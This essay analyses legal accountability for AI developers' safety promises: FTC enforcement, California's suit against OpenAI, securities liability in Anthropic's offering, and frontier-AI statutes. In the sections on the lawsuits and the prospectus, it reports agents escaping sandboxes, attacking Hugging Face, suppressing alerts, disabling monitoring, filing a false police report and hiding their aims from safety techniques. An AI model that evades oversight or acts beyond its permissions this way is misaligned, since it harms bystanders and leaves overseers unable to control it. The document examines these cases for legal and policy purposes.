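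Companies also describe their promises as goals, but this does not always protect them. Coca-Cola announced targets such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025, along with more general statements about a sustainable future. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, arguing that these statements gave a false picture of one of the world's largest plastic polluters. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirational. The District's highest court reversed that decision in August 2024, in *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola*. It reasoned that consumers might infer from a stated goal that the company was taking serious steps towards it, and that several statements could mislead together even if no single one did.

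The ruling only allowed the case to continue and does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning fits safety frameworks well. Anthropic presents its Frontier Safety Roadmap as a set of goals, so missing a date on it would not by itself be deceptive. If Anthropic published a goal and then assigned nobody to work on it, a claim like Earth Island's would be much stronger.

Promises about the future raise another difficulty, because a company can make one honestly and fail to keep it. Anthropic presumably meant its pause clause in 2023. If so, the clause was not misleading when it appeared, and Anthropic did not make it misleading by changing its mind in 2026. But a company effectively repeats a policy on its website to every new visitor. Once it knows it isn't following the policy, it is misinforming them about its present conduct. The FTC's 1983 list of practices it had found deceptive includes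 failing to perform promised services.

Section 5 is therefore much better suited to promises that a company secretly breaks than to those it openly drops. Anthropic announced version 3.0 when it dropped the pause clause, so customers could see that the promise had gone. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power is a better target because, if Fortune's sources were right, the superalignment team never got close to that share while the pledge was still public. However, an agency would struggle to show that the pledge was material, since few people subscribe to ChatGPT based on how OpenAI divides its chips among research teams.

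### Unread promises and harm to bystanders

The FTC has enforced privacy policies even though few people read them. But a safety framework mostly concerns experiments inside a laboratory rather than the reader's own data, so it is harder to show that a framework nobody read affected anyone's choice of chatbot. An agency would do better to rely on promises the developer repeats to buyers, such as those in launch announcements and on the security pages that corporate customers check before they sign.

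Consumer protection law can also cover statements outside advertising, at least in California. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using suppliers that mistreated their workers, and Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that some of these statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech, which has less protection under the First Amendment than political speech. The court reasoned that Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely buyers, in order to protect its sales.

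Most of a system card fits that description. A chief executive's essay about how AI might change civilisation would be harder to call commercial speech, though a paragraph in it about the company's own safeguards might qualify. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling on the question, and Nike then settled for $1.5 million. While the suit was pending, Nike declined to publish its corporate responsibility report. AI developers could react the same way and withhold documents that watchdogs depend on.

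Deception law is poorly suited to cases where the victim is a bystander. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and they would have done the same damage if OpenAI had never made claims about its sandboxes or said anything else about safety. An agency could still argue that OpenAI misled its own customers, but an order to stop misleading them would not make the models any easier to contain.

The FTC's power over "unfair" practices partly fills this gap because it doesn't require a false statement. The agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim over insecure D-Link routers and cameras because the FTC had identified only a possibility of harm, not an actual incident, but he let most of its claims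 about D-Link's security advertising go ahead. An unfairness claim about an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened could fail for the same reason, although the FTC could cite the attack on Hugging Face as an actual incident.

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the agency opened the inquiry that summer to examine risks the companies' technology might pose to consumers.

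In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

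The FTC is using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices, but it has not accused any company of wrongdoing in this investigation. The documents it requested could support a claim of either kind. Incident reports could show deception, if a developer's public claims were false, or unfairness, if it exposed people to harm they couldn't avoid. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord, so the same official can both ask companies to cooperate voluntarily and compel them to testify.

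In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which the marketing of AI products would carry implied promises of accuracy. The idea has some basis in ordinary deception law. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when, according to the agency, tests showed 53%. Unlike Workado, however, the companies the proposal concerns have not stated an accuracy figure.

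One objection is that developers routinely warn users that chatbots make mistakes, so a reasonable person might not infer a promise of accuracy from an advertisement for a helpful assistant. The FTC could answer that a small warning doesn't cancel the impression left by a large advertising campaign. A harder objection is that enforcing an implied promise of accuracy on disputed subjects such as politics would require the agency to decide which answers are accurate, which would raise serious free speech questions. A policy statement also only announces how the FTC reads the law, so a judge could disagree with it.

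The proposal's reasoning could extend to safety frameworks, though it doesn't address them. If advertising an assistant for office work implies that its answers are accurate, advertising a model as safe could imply that its developer follows its own safety policy.

### California v. OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to treat a developer's safety assurances as deceptive. It followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly took part over about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance.

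The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. In the introduction to the complaint, the California Attorney General summarises OpenAI's assurances and describes what he says the company was really doing. The state has not yet proved these allegations in court.

| Assurance attributed to OpenAI | What the state alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections in its public models when it trained and tested experimental ones |
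| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| It monitored its models robustly | It failed to follow its own policies and learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its sandboxes could stop models from breaking out and causing damage | Agents got out of a "flawed and exploitable" test environment, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

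According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. About 1,200 agents allegedly used a shared message board, and about 700 of them allegedly went on to attack Hugging Face with some 17,600 hostile actions. If a court accepted the state's argument about monitoring, a safety framework could serve as evidence of deception even if it wasn't part of any contract.

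The deception claim about oversight looks stronger than the one about sandboxes. If OpenAI told customers that it watched such tests constantly, its admission that its reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations comes close to conceding that the statement was false. OpenAI could say that it honestly believed the sandboxes were secure and that its models found a flaw nobody knew about. Honesty is not a complete defence, because a court can find a statement misleading without finding that the speaker lied. But it will matter where OpenAI made its statements and how it worded them, since a statement that it "aims to" test models in secure environments is far easier to defend than a statement that it does.

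California's law suits a case like this because it covers any business practice that is "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to show that anyone relied on OpenAI's statements. SB 53, the state's newer law on frontier developers, also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026), but the caption of the complaint does not cite it.

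The nuisance claim covers harm to bystanders. A public nuisance, such as polluted air or a blocked road, is an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. California can win on this claim without proving that OpenAI deceived anyone.

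Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and pollution. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover marketing a lawful product. California's theory against OpenAI is more traditional in one way, because it concerns something dangerous that escaped from the defendant's premises, as fumes escape from a factory. The state must still show that a series of break-ins at particular organisations endangered the public at large.

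Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Headwaters Wire reports that one subpoena was dated 30 September, less than seven weeks before the suit.

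OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports him saying that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. Pusateri also said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account.

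Other companies' escapes are a weak answer to the deception claim, because they have no bearing on whether OpenAI told the truth about its own tests. They are more relevant to the nuisance claim, where a court may ask what a reasonable developer would have done. The new safeguards could help OpenAI resist an injunction, since a judge who thinks the danger has passed has less reason to grant one. California will presumably point to OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

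### Other plaintiffs

Four nonprofit groups filed a related case in the same court in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege several incidents, including one in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another in which an agent got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts.

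Private groups, unlike Bonta, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging. California's voters added this requirement in 2004. When Kasky sued Nike, anyone could bring a case on behalf of the public. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement if it diverted staff and resources to counter a threat to its mission. The nonprofits may therefore have standing, but they will probably have to prove what they spent and why.

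Other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, which is closer to ordinary consumer protection. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Florida also wants a court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). All these states allege that the people OpenAI misled were also the people who got hurt, so they don't have to explain how a false statement to customers harmed someone who wasn't a customer.

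### What a regulator can win

California is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices and end the alleged nuisance, along with civil penalties and the profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the money as damages, but the caption refers to civil penalties, which punish the defendant rather than compensate victims. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. If the court instead counted one violation for each Californian who saw a misleading statement, and a million had, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

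Courts have counted individual communications as separate violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted items such as individual brochures and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each.

The FTC has less power to collect money for a first offence. It used to ask federal judges to make companies repay what consumers had lost. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency relied on allows only injunctions, and overturned an order for $1.27 billion against a payday lending business. The FTC can still seek money by a slower route, in which it must first win an administrative case and then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer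 that broke a safety promise for the first time would probably face an order about its future conduct but no penalty.

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that typically lasts twenty years, and a company that violates one can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges in 2011, but it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to undergo regular outside assessments. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

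A similar order could forbid a developer to misrepresent how far it follows its safety framework. Each secret departure from the framework would then carry a penalty, but the developer could still amend the framework openly. To require particular safeguards, the FTC would have to specify them precisely in the order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because it considered the standard too vague to enforce. An order that merely copied the Accord's "robust internal controls" could fail for the same reason. Courts will interpret a vague term to settle a contract dispute, but they are much less willing to punish a company for disobeying an unclear order.

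## Can shareholders sue over safety statements?

Shareholders can sue over a false safety statement if it cost them money, but they usually lose when the statement was only a general promise to behave well. A developer takes on much more risk when it sells shares to the public, because it is then liable for false statements in its offering documents even if it believed them. Anthropic took on that liability in November 2026. But these lawsuits protect the value of shares, and shareholders may be better off if a company breaks an expensive safety promise.

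### What a shareholder has to prove

Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, covers misleading statements connected with the purchase or sale of shares. A shareholder who sues under it must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The shareholder must also prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Finally, the shareholder must prove that he or she relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

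Intent is often the hardest part to show. Since 1995, shareholders have had to start their case by setting out facts that make dishonesty at least as likely as any innocent explanation. They normally can't demand the company's internal documents until they have done this, so they depend on leaks, former employees and what the company has published.

Shareholders can prove reliance more easily than the plaintiffs in the promissory estoppel cases. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that people who buy shares on a well-developed market rely on the price, which reflects public information about the company. A pension fund that had never opened a system card could therefore sue over a false statement in one. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price.

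The price must also have fallen because the truth came out. Suppose a developer says that it monitors all its internal models, and its shares fall from $100 to $90 when a newspaper reports that it monitors only half of them. Someone who bought at the inflated price of $100 may have a claim for up to $10 a share. Someone who sold the day before the report has no loss to recover, and no shareholder has a claim if the lie never comes out.

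### The same sentence on a website and in a prospectus

In March 2025 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If that statement had been false because Anthropic had already trained such a model without those safeguards, an investor who bought shares privately could have sued under Rule 10b-5. The investor would have had to prove that Anthropic had been dishonest or reckless. Because the shares did not trade on a public market, there was no market price for the statement to distort, so the investor would also have had to prove that the statement influenced the purchase.

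The same sentence would be much riskier in a registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it offers shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over a materially false statement in that document or a required material fact that the company left out. They don't have to prove intent and usually don't have to prove reliance. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

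The potential liability can be very large. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and the offering covered 1.127 billion shares by the time it closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). If the price fell to $60 and every buyer still held their shares, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $26 billion. Anthropic could reduce its liability by proving that some of the fall had causes other than its safety statements, such as a weak market for technology shares.

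Blog posts are also riskier for a listed company. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, after which a post about its safeguards could affect their price. Investors suing over such a post would still have to prove intent, because section 11 doesn't cover blog posts.

### Codes of conduct

Most claims that a company violated its own published principles fail because courts treat the principles as aspirations or puffery. The best-known example is the Ninth Circuit's *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethical standards after a scandal over how its investigators obtained journalists' and directors' phone records. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company said he had broken its code of conduct, in part by filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and investors sued.

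The court ruled against the shareholders. It considered the code "inherently aspirational" because the code described how employees should behave and did not guarantee that they all did. The judges also worried that ruling for the shareholders would turn every kind of corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud, because nearly every listed company has a code and securities rules effectively require one.

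*Singh v. Cigna* (Second Circuit, 2019) is harder on investors, who lost even though the statements were closer to a factual claim. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with Medicare's rules. In January 2016, Medicare officials barred it from enrolling new customers in some plans because of serious and long-running violations. The court considered the statements generic and thought that Cigna's accompanying warnings about how complicated the rules were conveyed caution more than confidence. The investors had also cited Cigna's code of ethics, but the court called its general statements about integrity and compliance a "textbook example of puffery".

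Even if a court does not dismiss a vague statement as puffery, the statement may not have affected the share price. Goldman Sachs spent more than a decade fighting investors over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". In 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic such statements were when deciding whether they had affected the price. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the investors could not sue as a class, which in practice ends most cases of this kind.

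These decisions would probably protect a company that says "we are committed to responsible AI". They offer less protection for a safety framework, which can specify a test, a threshold and what the company will do when a model crosses it. xAI's 50% limit on lying, for example, is easier to check than anything in Hewlett-Packard's code.

### Specific claims, and risks that have already happened

A safety statement is more likely to support a lawsuit if it makes a specific claim about what the company is doing now. The coal company Massey Energy reported an injury rate that it said was better than the industry's. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that the reported rate was false. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

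The statement doesn't have to be in a financial filing. The Brazilian mining company Vale had said in sustainability reports that all its dams were certified as stable. One collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors, and the company settled for $55.9 million in 2023. The SEC can bring a fraud case without proving that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. A system card could play the same role as Vale's reports if a developer used it to assure investors that outside experts had tested a model.

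Courts also look at how much of the company's work a safety claim covers. BP's investors alleged that the company had implied that a safety management system covered its operations in the Gulf of Mexico, although the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010. An AI developer would be open to a similar claim if it told investors that it monitored its models when it actually exempted the most dangerous tests.

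A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet, Google's parent company, discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors, which included a warning that such problems could occur, had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed a fraud claim to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same court reached a similar result in a case against Facebook in 2023, but some other courts have been less willing to read a warning that something could happen as a claim that it hasn't happened already.

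Developers often express safety judgements as opinions, such as "we believe the risk of catastrophe is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion. If a developer had formed its belief after its own test team warned that the tests were unreliable, a reasonable investor would want to know. But a company doesn't have to report every dissenting view, and there will nearly always be some dissent about AI risk.

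### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and amended it at least three times before the SEC declared it effective on 18 November. On the cover, Anthropic presents its status as a public benefit corporation as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", then explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its mission. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the registration statement took effect, contains the same passage.

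A court would very likely treat the cover's reference to a "commitment" to safety as puffery because it is so general. The same is true of the claim on Anthropic's website for the offering that the company is "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks". The risk factors are more specific. The table lists the main ones about safety, based on *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) and *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

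| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Present fact or possibility? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI | It could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Possibility |
| Claude's work inside Anthropic | Claude writes a large and growing share of the code and does more and more of the research, including safety research | Present fact |
| Misalignment in that work | It could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls" | Possibility |
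| Safety techniques | Models have become better at getting around some of them, including by hiding their aims | Present fact |
| Alignment measurement | Anthropic's ability to measure it "may decline as a result" | Possibility |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Possibility |
| FTC investigation | It could bring significant costs and changes to model design | Possibility |
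| Anthropic's views on safety | They could attract "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" | Possibility |

Anthropic warned about models escaping its controls after Claude models had already got into other organisations' systems. The warning resembles Alphabet's mistake in that respect, but Anthropic had publicly reported those four cases before it filed, so investors would struggle to argue that it had hidden them. They would have a stronger claim if Anthropic had known of a serious fifth case on 18 November and left it out.

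The same reasoning applies to the FTC's investigation. Curi reports that the agency's document demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents. On the day Anthropic filed, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic had disclosed the investigation, so shareholders would find it hard to sue merely because it proved expensive. The more serious risk is that the FTC finds a document showing that a statement in the prospectus was false. Shareholders could then use the agency's evidence in their own case.

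Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan suggests that it contains "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, and counts about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since the warnings may be extreme for a company going public but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. For example, Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

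The filing did lead Anthropic to disclose one fact that its safety policy had not. In the November amendment, the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its lawyers presumably saw that omitting this could make the company liable to everyone who bought shares.

OpenAI has raised its money in private sales, which are covered by Rule 10b-5 but not by section 11. Its investors can therefore sue over false assurances about safety, but they have to prove dishonesty or recklessness, and they can't use a market price to show that they relied on the assurances. If OpenAI offers shares to the public, it will face the same strict liability under section 11 as Anthropic.

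### Do the warnings weaken the promise?

Warnings to investors make a safety promise less useful to shareholders who sue. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares after reading that its models may escape its controls can't easily claim to have expected otherwise, and Cigna benefited from much milder warnings. Investors would also find it hard to complain that Anthropic had changed its safety policy, because the company has published nine versions and lists the earlier revisions in the policy itself.

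Congress gave companies a defence for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but excluded initial public offerings from it. A similar, older doctrine developed by courts does cover those offerings. Neither excuses a false statement about the present, so a developer that falsely claims to test every model before release cannot defend that claim by warning that its tests may fail.

The warnings in a prospectus also don't change what a company promised everyone else. A customer who reads Anthropic's safety policy has no reason to check a prospectus for qualifications. In a consumer protection case, the prospectus might even help the customer. If a company told customers that it could reliably detect misaligned models but warned investors that its ability to do so might decline, a regulator could use the warning to show what the company knew.

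Vague descriptions of compliance protect a company more than precise ones. In August 2025, Anthropic's Transparency Hub described how the company was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025). Somebody could check whether Anthropic was meeting a commitment, but almost any effort counts as "working towards" one. The phrase alone doesn't identify which commitments Anthropic had met, so it would be hard to prove false.

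### Directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim over two crashes of the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

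Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so a board that never discussed it would risk liability. But the board's duty of oversight mostly concerns breaches of law, and courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. A board that received regular safety reports and knowingly approved a departure from a voluntary policy would probably not be liable, unless a law required the company to follow that policy. Any money recovered would normally go to the company, not to the public.

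Anthropic's directors also have the balancing duty described on the prospectus cover. In a listed public benefit corporation, only shareholders who together own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty. At the offering price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. An investment fund or a wealthy campaigner could afford that, but it would still have to persuade a court that no sensible director could have struck the balance the board did. People who own no shares can't sue under this provision, even if the company's conduct endangers them.

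### When investors want the promise broken

A shareholder's interests can be the opposite of the public's. If a developer keeps a promise to pause, it loses sales and its share price may fall. If it secretly breaks the promise and nothing goes wrong, shareholders gain. They have a legal claim only if the breach becomes known and the price drops. The company then pays the damages, partly at the expense of its remaining shareholders.

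Investors may not recover all their losses even after a disaster. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to let people who had bought BP shares before the Deepwater Horizon explosion sue as a class. They argued that BP had understated the risk of a disaster. The court thought it would have to examine each buyer's decision separately, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

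Shareholders could even sue because a company was too careful. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 30 November, ten days after the offering closed, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Someone who bought at $83 might have a claim if Anthropic had already decided on the pause by 18 November and failed to tell investors. If it decided later, the prospectus was not false on that point when it took effect.

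Most large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so a catastrophe caused by one AI developer would hurt their other holdings. They may therefore want each developer to be more cautious than its own profits justify. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made a version of this argument in a Delaware lawsuit, claiming that the directors should consider how Meta's conduct affects its shareholders' other investments. The court dismissed his case in 2024, holding that directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company.

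Anthropic's directors have more freedom to consider the public, and its ordinary shareholders have little power to stop them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors they might find it difficult to replace directors and managers. This arrangement makes it easier for the company to keep an expensive promise but leaves outside shareholders unable to insist that it does. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, covering the risks to everyone other than investors.

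## What changes when a law requires developers to follow their own policies?

When a law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, breaking one becomes illegal, and a court or regulator can overrule the company's reading of an unclear clause. Such laws do much less to stop a company from promising very little. California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a code of practice that serves much the same purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate, looser document for legal compliance and kept their more detailed policies voluntary.

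### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test exempts small companies. However, the computing test can miss risky models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

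A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer only has to describe its approach, so it could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it hires them when it sees fit. The law firm Steptoe notes that initial proposals would have required third-party audits. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, quoted in Fortune, thinks the law sets a very low minimum because a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", provided it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

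The framework also only has to cover "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes carried out without human supervision, or escape from human control. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power and its "merge and assist" clause therefore remain voluntary.

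Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor its internal models "robustly". The table shows what SB 53 does to that promise.

| Provision | Effect on "robust monitoring" |
| --- | --- |
| Duty to comply with the framework | A developer with no monitoring breaks the law; if the monitoring is weak, a judge decides whether it was robust |
| Report with each new model | The developer must summarise what it did to fulfil the framework, which gives outsiders something to check |
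| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | The developer can't claim robust monitoring when it knows the monitors were off |
| Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | An honest claim based on a defensible reading of "robust" is safe |
| Rule on changes | If the developer deletes "robust", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Enforcement | Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the developer's reading stands unless that office contests it |
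| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

The good-faith exception applies to the ban on false statements but not to the duty to comply. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge might have found OpenAI's reading of its safeguard clause sincere and reasonable but wrong. The exception would then have protected OpenAI's statement that it had complied. But OpenAI would still have broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards, and its good faith could at most have reduced the penalty.

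A developer might object that it's unfair to fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule, as LabMD successfully argued against the FTC's order on data security. The objection is weaker here because the developer wrote the rule and could have made it clearer. But SB 53 adds little when a clause leaves a decision to the developer. For example, a developer that promises monitoring "as appropriate" has to do only what it honestly considers appropriate.

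SB 53's rule on policy changes is weaker than Anthropic's voluntary commitment to publish a revised policy no later than the day it takes effect. Under SB 53, a developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model that depends on the change, and justify the change up to 30 days later. The law sets no standard for that justification. The rule also covers only a "material modification", so a company that describes its change as a clarification, as OpenAI did in February, may conclude that it doesn't have to justify it.

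### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

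New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If the office uses that power broadly, it could specify what a developer must state about its monitoring before a dispute arises. In California, the meaning of an unclear clause may stay unsettled until the attorney general sues.

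The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can show that they are doing this by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories and notes that Meta declined. Meta must still obey the Act but has to demonstrate its compliance some other way.

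The Code calls for more content than SB 53 does. METR's (2025) template, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, has sections for risk tiers, estimates of when models will reach the higher tiers, evidence that safeguards work, and a method for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer still chooses the tiers and safeguards, but the European Commission's AI Office can ask what the developer meant by them, demand documents, and run its own tests on the model. The Commission can also restrict or recall the model and, under Article 101 of the Act, fine the developer.

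| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Size test | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same revenue threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new financial services office | European Commission, through the AI Office |
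| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the EU, a signatory that breaks its own framework loses its easiest way of showing that it has obeyed the Act. It does not automatically owe a fine, because the Commission must first decide whether it has complied.

### Two documents instead of one

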